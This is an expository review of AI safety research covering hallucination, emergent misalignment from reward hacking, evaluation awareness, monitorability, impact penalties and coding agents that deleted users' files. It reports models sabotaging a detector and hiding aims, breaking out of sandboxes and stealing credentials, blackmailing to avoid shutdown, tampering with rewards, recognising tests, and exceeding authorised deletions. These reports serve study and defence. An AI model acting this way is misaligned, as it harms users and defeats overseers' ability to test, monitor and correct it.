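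Two papers from 2025 support this. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* reports that varied training data is critical, but that CLIP still fails on some kinds of image. Adding a style to the training data didn't always help CLIP recognise new kinds of object in that style. In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, an older robustness method that trains the whole image model to ignore differences between styles did worse than ordinary fine-tuning, possibly because CLIP forgot what it had learned in pre-training. A new method that ignores those differences only in the final decision did better than ordinary fine-tuning, so specialised methods may still be useful on top of pre-training.

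Pre-training seems to help mainly by making fewer inputs unfamiliar. For a product, this is nearly as good as true generalisation, because a user who submits a sketch doesn't care whether the model has already seen thousands of them. Labs have extended the approach to post-training, as DeepSeek did by training V4.1-Flash on varied tasks. The approach is weak on inputs that the data barely covers.

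For language models, that includes obscure facts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, showed mathematically why a pre-trained model gets some of them wrong even if every document it learned from is correct. Writing a true statement is at least as hard as recognising one. If a model's probabilities serve as a test of whether statements are valid, then, leaving out some usually small correction terms,

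$$\text{rate of generated errors} \gtrsim 2 \times \text{rate of misclassified statements}$$

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pre-trained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector scores how much an input differs from the training data. If the score passes a threshold, the system can decline to answer or refer the case to a person.

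Detecting inputs that differ from the training data makes sense for a tumour detector, because slides from a new hospital may look different. It is harder to do for a chatbot. A question about a stranger's birthday looks just like thousands of questions in the training data, even if the model has never seen the answer. Frontier labs don't seem to describe detectors of unfamiliar inputs as a regular step for their language models, so these detectors count as academic by the definition used here.

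Other industries have made checks of this kind routine, partly because their products have written limits. By the car industry's standard definitions, a highly automated vehicle may drive itself only under stated conditions, such as certain roads and weather. If it is about to leave those conditions and nobody takes over, it must bring itself to a safe state. The European Union requires makers of medical devices to monitor their products after sale. Those rules cover much more than changes in data, but they give manufacturers a reason to check whether a model does worse at a new hospital.

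### Confidence and calibration

With language models, researchers more often check whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model is calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct, and likewise at other confidence levels.

People can be fairly good at recognizing when they don't know something. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* describes a test in which five people identified 37 breeds of cat and dog from photographs and could answer "I don't know". They were right on 53.7% of all the images, but on 69.7% of those they chose to answer. After seeing one example of each breed, they were right on 75.7% of all the images, and almost all of the improvement was on images they had been unsure about. CLIP, which had to choose a breed for every image, was right on 93.5%.

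Large language models also have some of this ability. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites 2022 work by Kadavath and colleagues that found larger models were reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 described the model as well calibrated after pre-training and clearly less so after post-training, which included RLHF.

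The difference fits what each stage rewards. In pre-training, a model is penalised if it gives 90% probability to a word that turns up only 60% of the time. In RLHF, it earns reward for answers people like, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that this favours confident answers whether or not they are right. But the GPT-4 test used the probabilities the model gave to multiple-choice options, which ordinary users don't see. They have to judge the model's confidence from its wording, so a model could have well-calibrated probabilities and still sound certain about everything.

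### Why guessing pays

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model presents as fact. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

They argue that such guesses survive post-training because most tests reward them. A typical benchmark gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure can expect 0.1 points from guessing and none from admitting ignorance, so it should always guess. If a wrong answer instead costs $k$ points, a model with confidence $p$ should answer only when

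$$p - k(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

When a mistake costs one point, guessing pays only above 50% confidence. When it costs three, the threshold is 75%.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* lists eight widely used benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including GPQA for science and SWE-bench for coding. Kalai and colleagues want the major benchmarks to change their scoring, because they expect more hallucination tests to help little while those benchmarks still favour models that guess. Reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail grader creates the same incentive more directly, since a guess sometimes earns a reward and "I don't know" never does.

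The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show how much of the problem comes from scoring. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* gives two other explanations. One is that human raters prefer answers that agree with them, so RLHF teaches models to please people. The other is a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. The proof appears to count any mismatch as a hallucination, so it is less discouraging than it sounds. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model can avoid false statements by always answering "I don't know". Such a model would be useless, so the practical question is how often a model should abstain.

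### Hallucination tests in system cards

Anthropic and OpenAI both routinely include hallucination tests in their system cards. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview reports separate tests for factual questions, multilingual factual questions, questions with false premises, and hallucinations about the model's input.

According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of that card, Mythos Preview had the best results of any Claude model tested on nearly every measure of honesty. The card's definition of honesty includes not guessing when confidence is low.

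A model's share of correct answers doesn't show how much it guesses. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and loses a point for each mistake. Its net score could be anywhere from 20, if it got all the other questions wrong, to 60, if it abstained on all of them.

A new model could also abstain less often than its predecessor and so give more right answers and more wrong ones. Some users may prefer that, but they would have more errors to catch.

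A model can be very good at recalling facts but much worse at abstaining when it doesn't have the answer. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first for recalling facts on AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, but 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it didn't have the right one. Suppose one model answers 70 out of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on the other 30, while a second answers 50 correctly, gets 10 wrong and abstains on 40. The first gives more correct answers, but a user who trusts every answer will form three times as many false beliefs.

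OpenAI tests its models on real conversations in which users of earlier models reported factual errors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors in these conversations than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially when it had little time to reason. OpenAI warns that these are unusually difficult cases, so the error rates don't apply to ordinary use. The selection may also favour Astra, because if some of the earlier models resembled Sol, Sol would tend to repeat their mistakes. The results also don't show whether Astra made fewer errors because it knew more or because it abstained more often.

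In another test, OpenAI gave the models a task that would normally need a search, but the search tool was broken. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra did. The test covers something close to what Amodei and colleagues wanted from an agent, which was to recognise that it lacks something it needs and respond sensibly. But a broken tool is much easier for a model to detect than a gap in its own knowledge.

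## Distributional shift: does good behaviour carry over to new situations?

In a well-known reinforcement learning experiment, an agent earned its reward by collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video-game level. It learned to run to the right, and it kept doing so when researchers moved the coin. Højmark and colleagues cite this as a case of a model producing the right outputs for the wrong reasons. Getting the coin and running right had earned the same reward throughout training, so the reward did not favour learning one over the other.

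"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" treated distributional shift almost entirely as a loss of accuracy, such as when a speech recogniser fails in a noisy kitchen. It barely considered systems like the coin agent, which stay competent in a new setting but stop behaving as their designers trained them to. Language models have made this kind of shift important, because a model that learned to be honest in short conversations may later spend ten hours running commands on a company's servers.

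### From cheating on tests to sabotage

Training a model to misbehave in one narrow way can make it misbehave in many others. Jan Betley and colleagues named this emergent misalignment in 2025, after they fine-tuned a model to write insecure code and it began giving malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming. Labs don't normally train their products to write insecure code, but models do learn reward hacking by accident in real training, so researchers at Anthropic tested whether it has the same effect.

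MacDiarmid and colleagues, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), taught a pre-trained model some ways of cheating on programming tests by describing them either in its prompt or in invented documents that it trained on. One trick ends the program with a success code before any test can fail. Another returns an object that Python treats as equal to whatever the test compares it with. They then trained the model with RL on real coding environments from Anthropic's own training, in which the tricks worked.

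The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also got worse on their tests for other kinds of misconduct. When they asked it to work on the code for their study, it tried to sabotage a tool for detecting reward hacking 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, it reasoned in half of its responses about how to look well-behaved while hiding other aims.

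The RL had not rewarded any of that. A plausible explanation is that the pre-training data included a lot of text about cheats, and cheats in books and news stories tend to have other faults as well. Making cheating more probable may have made those faults more probable too.

After ordinary safety training, which used RLHF on chat-like prompts, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. This is the coin problem again, because that training rewards a model that is honest only in conversation as much as one that is honest everywhere. Safety training on more varied situations worked better.

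In another remedy, inoculation prompting, developers tell the model in the training prompt that cheating is acceptable, for instance because it helps them find faults in the training environments. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that the model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its misconduct elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. Permission probably changes what cheating implies about the model's character, much as bluffing at poker doesn't make someone a liar. The result supports the explanation about character, because the model practised the same tricks with and without permission.

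Inoculation prompting does not prevent the cheating itself, so labs still have to close the loopholes that allow it. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun using a mildly worded version when training Claude.

The effect looks less dependable outside Anthropic. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, repeated the experiment on four open models from the Olmo and GPT-OSS families. All four learned to cheat in most runs when the prompt described the tricks, but the misconduct that followed was inconsistent and appeared mainly on a few tests. In one of the worst runs, an Olmo model with 32 billion parameters framed a colleague 27% of the time but misbehaved 7% of the time or less on each of the other three tests.

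Some of the misconduct may not have come from cheating. Two of the four models had already got worse after training on the invented documents, before any RL. MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen this in their own experiments. Golechha and colleagues also tried inoculation prompting, but their results were too noisy to show whether it helped. The basic finding now has some support from a second team, but the 12% and 50% figures probably depend a lot on the model and its training.

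### Eighty flawed environments

MacDiarmid and colleagues had told their model how to cheat. In 2026 Anthropic ran a test closer to a real accident. It trained a model the size of its Opus models on 80 RL environments from its own production work. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), models had hacked some of these environments in real training runs, and quality reviews had found the others hackable.

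Anthropic then put the model through cybersecurity exercises in which another language model simulated the results of its commands. The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. In one exercise it checked whether its target was real, concluded that it was, and attacked anyway. In other tests it tampered with its own reward function and gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Before the extra training, the model had never launched an unauthorised attack. Anthropic's public models did nothing as bad in the same simulations.

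The researchers found no sign that the model was trying to preserve itself, sabotage research or earn reward beyond its current task. It behaved well when no grader was visible. The 2025 model had reasoned about malicious goals, whereas this one mostly pursued a high score, much like the late versions of o3 that Højmark and colleagues tested.

A model with such a narrow aim is harder to catch, though it may sound less alarming. The researchers found it very hard to tell from normal alignment tests that anything was wrong with this one, so a lab that had trained it by accident might have released it.

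Comparing the model with an earlier version of itself can't separate the effects of cheating from those of additional RL of any kind. Comparing it with the public models helps, because they had also been through a great deal of RL, but on environments that Anthropic had at least tried to clean up. Another limitation is that the attacks were simulated, and a model might act differently if it were sure they were real.

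### Teaching reasons instead of examples

Good behaviour can spread in the same way. In 2025 Anthropic found that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced the problem in the Claude 4 models to their safety training, nearly all of which consisted of chats without tools. Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, also worked on this study.

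Kutasov and colleagues think that in situations safety training didn't cover well enough, the model fell back on what it had learned in pre-training. It treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way science fiction often does. One clue is that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

Researchers tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it then took the unethical option, averaged over three scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

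| Extra training data | Amount (tokens) | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | about 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of dilemmas with reasoning about values | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

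The 15% is surprising because the roughly 10,000 examples barely helped, even though every one showed an AI turning down a temptation very like the ones in the test. Examples that explained the refusal helped far more.

The advice data is the best evidence of transfer because it is so unlike the test. In the training examples, a person has the dilemma and the AI only talks about it, while in the test the AI has the dilemma and can act. The model trained on this data also did best on a broader automated audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. A model wrote each piece of advice and then rewrote it to fit Claude's constitution, and misconduct rose to 19% when the researchers skipped the rewriting.

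Training on dilemmas similar to the test reduced misconduct on the test but not on the broader audit. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it makes a model look safer and spoils the test that would have revealed the problem. Anthropic had used it on the released models Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

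Another method was to train on documents about the constitution, together with stories about AIs that behave admirably. Training on a large set of these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories dealt specifically with blackmail. In a separate experiment on smaller models, RL preserved the benefits of training on the constitution and further improved the models' behaviour.

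An example of good behaviour fits many possible motives, and documents of this kind may work by showing the model which one is meant. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained two models on documents about different specifications (written accounts of how a model should behave), then gave both the same alignment fine-tuning. The two models could end up with different values.

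AI agents can also find training methods that transfer to new situations. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best fixes also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. However, public benchmarks already measure these faults, and faults that nobody has written a test for are harder to address.

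### Why Anthropic still calls the transfer poor

Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's interpretability team was much more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the obvious method transferred badly, and they tried many datasets to find one that transferred better. They tested mostly small and medium-sized models on a few invented scenarios. They don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to hack in environments that reward hacking, which caused the trouble in the 80-environment study.

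By December Anthropic also had evidence from real systems. Four Claude models had reached the open internet and broken into outsiders' systems during cybersecurity exercises that a partner company had set up wrongly. Anthropic attributed the models' behaviour to recklessness in pursuit of a task and biased reasoning about whether the internet was real. It had seen milder forms of both in earlier tests, but its pre-release audits gave no warning of anything this serious.

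Follow-up work gives some grounds for hope. Adding more alignment environments to RL reduced biased reasoning on a test Anthropic had kept out of training. In a simulated copy of the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. That's a large improvement, but 30% is still far too high for a model with access to real systems.

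Other companies' models have similar problems. In 2026 Anthropic published case studies of models from several developers sabotaging code and assisting fraud, among other misconduct. Its researchers were looking for such behaviour, so the cases don't show how common it is. Anthropic (2026) also points to an incident that nobody staged. A volunteer who maintains a popular programming library rejected a code change from an autonomous agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

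### When a model suspects a test

All the findings in this section depend on tests, which predict real behaviour only if the model acts the same way when it is not being tested. Capable models increasingly detect when they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

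Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate $m$ when it takes a situation to be real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a fraction $s$ of the tests, the measured rate is

$$(1 - s)\,m$$

With $s$ at 96% and $m$ at 5%, that comes to 0.2%, or about two bad results in 1,000 test runs. The lab could then expect about 50 in 1,000 real tasks. This is the worst case, because a model can consider that it's in a test and still act as it would have otherwise. The 96% therefore can't be used to work out how far off any test result is.

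Such results are hard to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's misalignment tests, and in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind attributed this to the model recognising that it was being tested. But Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the two models that Anthropic had trained on imitations of its test scenarios. Either the recognition or the training could produce a perfect score, and the training may have made the tests easier to recognise.

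Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In the real break-ins, Anthropic had incorrectly told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Claude Mythos 5 kept repeating that its surroundings were simulated while it published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. When Anthropic replayed the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. A model that habitually thinks "this is probably a test" may therefore take more care because it thinks it is being watched, or less because nothing seems to be at stake.

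The same uncertainty applies to the newer models' 30%. They took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the result doesn't show what they would do if they mistook a real environment for a simulated one.

Testers have tried to make their tests more realistic. UK AISI built simulated coding sessions that models from late 2025 could hardly tell from records of real Claude Code use. Later, it placed models in research tasks where sabotage was already under way and measured how often they actively continued it. Claude Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 3%, and Claude Opus 4.7 never. The institute advises caution about these figures, partly because models are getting better at noticing tests. Opus 4.7's result may reflect good behaviour, or the model may have recognised the test, as Sonnet 4.5 did.

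Reading a model's chain of thought used to help, because a suspicious model would often write its suspicion down, but this is becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

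Written reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it. Anthropic tested its newer monitors on records of the break-ins, and the ones that review a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because they also accepted the model's insistence that everything was simulated.

### Which checks are routine

Anthropic documents the most, and several of its practices are routine by the definition used here. Since Claude 4, it has assessed models' alignment during training, and it has applied the methods of *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. It also automatically reviews all RL environments before and during training runs.

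These reviews have led to disruptive decisions. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of RL on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had begun leaving notes for "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had learned this in environments whose prompts did mention one. In April the company froze changes to its production environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults, including reward hacking and broken tasks. Each flagged environment had to be fixed and recertified before it could return to training.

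Human review was part of the weakness. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. This resembles the lax oversight that Raji and Dobbe described at Uber.

Anthropic has since added tests modelled on the break-ins, including a badly configured exercise with no permitted solution. These will catch the same mistake if it happens again. Anthropic calls how to build a set of tests that gives a representative picture of a model in use "an open research problem". The company's interpretability researchers hope to avoid this problem by examining the model's internal activity. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate this activity into text, but according to Lindsey the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

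## Side effects: from impact penalties to coding agents that delete files

Tests cover harms that somebody thought of in advance, but nobody can think of everything a cleaning robot might damage while crossing a room. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" included side effects among its five problems for this reason. Its main suggested remedy was to penalise the robot for any change to the room, so that nobody had to list the harms. Researchers spent several years turning that idea into usable mathematics, mostly for agents in small simulated worlds. Paying customers encountered a different form of the problem when coding agents deleted their files.

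### Penalising change

The simplest penalty compares the room now with the room at the start. Amodei and colleagues saw that a robot with this penalty would resist every change, including changes it had no part in. If someone came in and ate a sandwich, the robot would lose reward. They preferred to compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing:

$$R'(s_t, a_t) = R(s_t, a_t) - \lambda\, d(s_t, s'_t)$$

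Here $R$ is the ordinary reward, $s_t$ is the actual state of the room, $s'_t$ is the state the room would be in without the robot, $d$ measures the difference between the two states, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. "Doing nothing" is harder to define than it sounds, since a robot that stops halfway through carrying a heavy box will drop it.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also suggested that an agent could learn a penalty from many different tasks, because knocking over furniture is bad in nearly all of them. Designers could also penalise an agent for having the power to change things, but then a robot might smash the vase at once to lose the power to smash it later.

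Most later work went into the choice of $d$. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed relative reachability in 2018. Their idea was that a broken vase matters because nobody can get back to a world in which it is whole. For every possible state $x$, they compared how easily the agent could reach $x$ from where it is now with how easily it could have reached $x$ from the baseline:

$$d(s_t, s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{x \in S} \max\big(\text{reach}(s'_t, x) - \text{reach}(s_t, x),\ 0\big)$$

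$S$ is the set of all states, and $\text{reach}$ runs from 0 for a state the agent can never get to up to 1 for the state it is already in. For example, a tiny world might have ten states, six of them with the vase intact, and negligible travel time between states. Breaking the vase makes those six states unreachable, so $d$ is 0.6, while walking around it leaves every state reachable. An earlier approach checked only whether the agent could return to its starting state, so an agent that had broken one vase had no reason to spare the next. Relative reachability increases the penalty with each further breakage.

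Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli took a different route in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). They gave the agent $N$ auxiliary goals, which it never has to pursue, and penalised any action that changed how well it could pursue them:

$$\text{penalty}(s,a) = \frac{\lambda}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

$Q_i(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent could expect on goal $i$ if it took action $a$ now and then did its best at that goal. The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing.

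Say the short route, through the vase, earns the robot 0.2 more than the way round. It has four auxiliary goals, and one of them needs an intact vase. That goal is worth 1 while the vase stands and 0 afterwards, and the other three don't depend on the vase. Breaking it therefore costs

$$\frac{\lambda}{4}(1 + 0 + 0 + 0) = \frac{\lambda}{4}$$

The robot takes the short route only while $0.2 > \lambda/4$, so it goes around the vase once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.8. If it had 40 auxiliary goals and still only one involved the vase, $\lambda$ would have to exceed 8. Turner and colleagues found that the choice of goals mattered less than this example suggests. Randomly generated goals were enough to make their agents careful, probably because an irreversible change tends to disturb many goals at once.

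The bars in the formula make every difference positive, so the formula also penalizes the agent for becoming more capable. This matters if the agent has an off switch. The agent loses no abilities by disabling the switch, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from doing so.

### Results in small worlds

DeepMind researchers led by Jan Leike released *AI Safety Gridworlds* in 2017, a set of simple grid environments for testing safety problems. Each environment has a reward that the agent sees and a hidden score that measures how well the agent behaves as the designers intended. In the environment for side effects, a box blocks the agent's path to its goal. The quickest route pushes the box into a corner, where it can't be moved again, while a slightly longer route leaves it movable. The reward doesn't depend on where the box ends up, and two standard RL agents pushed it into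 the corner.

Turner and colleagues tried their method on five small gridworlds, including a version of the box puzzle and one with an off switch. Their agent behaved as intended in all five. When the penalty covered only lost abilities, the agent disabled its off switch, as expected from the argument above.

These worlds are small enough for a computer to work through every state. Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley built *SafeLife* (2019) to be much harder. It uses the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns, and a separate measure tracks its effects on the rest. A program generates new levels so that the agent can't memorise them. Because patterns grow, move and collapse by themselves, the comparison with doing nothing is needed to separate the agent's effects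 from changes that would have happened anyway.

In 2020, Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli showed that attainable utility preservation could work in SafeLife with a single randomly generated auxiliary goal. The agent still did its tasks, with a modest drop in performance, and avoided many of the side effects that an ordinary agent caused. This was encouraging because the method had no information about which patterns the designers cared about. But SafeLife is a game on a grid, with only a handful of possible moves at each step.

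### Why the penalties stayed in research

The baseline caused the most trouble. Krakovna and colleagues described a conveyor belt carrying a vase towards the end, where it will fall and break. An agent earns a reward for taking the vase off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. To remove that deviation, the agent puts the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward.

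Turner and colleagues compared each action only with doing nothing at that moment. This removes the penalty's incentive for the agent to undo its earlier actions, but undoing them can sometimes prevent harm. Suppose an agent opens a door on its way out, and the wind will knock over a vase unless somebody shuts the door. Once the door is open, doing nothing means leaving it open, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to close it.

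Another problem is that relative reachability, in its basic form, gives every state equal weight, however little it matters. A coding agent can delete 40,000 temporary files without harm, but deleting one database file could put a company out of business. Designers could weight files by importance, but the penalty was meant to spare them from specifying what matters.

The penalty also discourages useful work. A user who asks a coding agent for a database migration wants thousands of changes, some of them hard to undo. A $\lambda$ large enough to prevent an accidental deletion might also prevent the migration. Attainable utility preservation even penalizes an agent for installing a tool that makes it better at other jobs.

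The method also doesn't fit neatly into current training, because it needs an estimate of every $Q_i$ for each action the agent might take. GRPO, which compares each attempt with others at the same task, doesn't train a model to estimate such values, so a lab would have to add one. The system cards and technical reports of frontier labs do not appear to describe an impact penalty of this kind in any frontier model, so impact penalties are academic by the definition used here.

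### Training an agent not to undo its user's work

A coding agent can do a lot of damage with a short command. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) lists "clean the folder" and "reset the branch" as instructions that can hide dangerous operations. The command "rm -rf" deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation or moving anything to the Trash. In Git, a hard reset discards changes the user hasn't yet saved as a version, and a forced push can overwrite colleagues' shared copy.

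OpenAI noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits the user had made during the task. A likely reason is that agents usually work alone on a project during training, so they treat an unexpected change as a mistake and revert it to return the project to a familiar state.

As a remedy, OpenAI simulated a second person during RL. This "user model" made edits that conflicted with the agent's work, and the agent earned reward if it did not revert them. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) describes the same training for the next model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it again, along with an instruction in the product to clarify conflicting edits with the user before continuing. Each card also describes a test of whether the model preserves the user's changes. This work is routine at OpenAI, since three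 cards published in under three months describe it.

Destructive accidents can be too rare for an agent to learn much from them through RL. If an agent destroys something once in 5,000 attempts and makes 16 attempts at each task, the accident will occur in training about once in every 300 tasks. By simulating the user, OpenAI made conflicts common and gave the model many chances to handle them correctly.

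OpenAI relied more on training for GPT-5.6, which came out in July 2026 in three sizes called Sol, Terra and Luna. It had tested and deployed earlier models with extra prompts that urged caution. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it trained the new models to avoid overwriting data even without such prompts, partly so that they could work more independently. The test places the user's changes in the agent's workspace and scores whether they survive.

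| Model | Avoided overwriting the user's data | Avoided it and completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

OpenAI calls Sol's score slightly below GPT-5.5's. Sol's failure rate was 17%, about two fifths higher than GPT-5.5's 12%. The test deliberately sets up conflicts, so neither figure resembles an everyday accident rate, and cautious prompts may have helped GPT-5.5. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6*, liked the move from prompts to training but called the lower score "a scary place to see performance going backwards".

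The second column guards against agents that score well by changing nothing. An agent could also protect the user's work by asking permission at every step, so OpenAI added an environment that checks whether the agent asks for confirmation when the task is clear and no policy requires it. Researchers on impact penalties had worried about agents too timid to be useful, and a company selling a coding agent has to measure that timidity.

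### The GPT-5.6 Sol deletions

Within days of the release, developers began posting about lost data. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes two cases. In one, the agent cleared the tables of a developer's database and then reported that it had "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests". In the other, an "rm -rf" command deleted almost all the files on technology investor Matt Shumer's Mac. He acknowledged that he had used full-access mode, in which the agent runs directly on the computer with no sandbox.

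OpenAI looked into a handful of reports, according to an explanation by Codex team lead Thibault Sottiaux that the developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on 16 July. Most commonly, the user had turned on full access without the sandbox or auto-review, a feature in which another model checks risky actions. The agent then tried to point HOME, the setting that tells programs where the user's personal folder is, to a temporary folder. It later deleted the real home folder instead of the temporary one, in what Sottiaux called "an honest mistake".

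Human programmers make the same mistake. It can happen, for example, when a new value for HOME applies to only one command, so a later clean-up command uses the original value.

Other agents had already caused the same kind of accident. Anthropic's Claude Code wiped most of a user's Mac. According to Claude's diagnosis, which Willison quoted in December 2025, a command meant to delete three project folders also ended with the symbol for the home folder. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a student reported losing 700 gigabytes from the rest of the drive after asking Codex to remove unnecessary files from a project. The student partly blamed the decision to grant full access.

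OpenAI said such incidents were extremely rare but shouldn't happen even in full-access mode. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* quotes Sottiaux's plan to change the model's standing instructions, steer more users towards safer permission settings, and add safeguards to the software around the model. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, an anonymous digest, reports that the eventual fix also included more RL safety training against destructive behaviour. If so, OpenAI treated the deletions much as labs treat a reward hack, by finding the particular failure and training against it.

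### What OpenAI had measured beforehand

OpenAI had warned of something like this before the deletions. It simulated Sol's use inside the company by having Sol continue records of real coding sessions from a fixed point, while another model imitated the results of its commands. A monitor then graded the last turn for misbehaviour on a scale from 0 to 4, where 3 means misaligned behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to.

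OpenAI found that Sol took severity-3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and saw an increase of similar size in real internal use. It said the model assumed that actions were allowed unless "explicitly and unambiguously prohibited". In one case, a user authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it picked three others, killed the programs running on them and forcibly removed working folders. Sol later acknowledged that unsaved work might be gone. In another case, a job couldn't read its files, so Sol searched for hidden login credentials and copied them to a different machine.

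Press and blog accounts give figures for the increase. In *The Agentic Blast Radius*, a personal blog post, Vaughan gives rates of "destructive behaviour" of 0.019% for Sol and 0.003% for GPT-5.5, and attributes them to OpenAI's card. The card's written account of the simulation includes neither figure, saying only that Sol's rate was higher and that absolute rates remained low. Even if the figures are right, they can't be rates of file deletion alone, because severity 3 also covers disabling monitoring, evading security controls and uploading sensitive data to unapproved services.

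At a rate of 0.019%, someone who went through 1,000 turns with the agent would have about a 17% chance of encountering at least one severity-3 action, compared with about 3% at the lower rate. Across millions of sessions, even a rate that looks negligible on a chart can regularly harm users.

The simulation is a limited forecast for customers because it drew on OpenAI's own staff, whose habits and machines differ from theirs. Staff often use the highest reasoning settings, and OpenAI suspects that the model's extra persistence at those settings caused part of the increase. The simulated sessions were still fairly realistic. When a model had to pick the real session from a pair, it wrongly chose the simulated one 42% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

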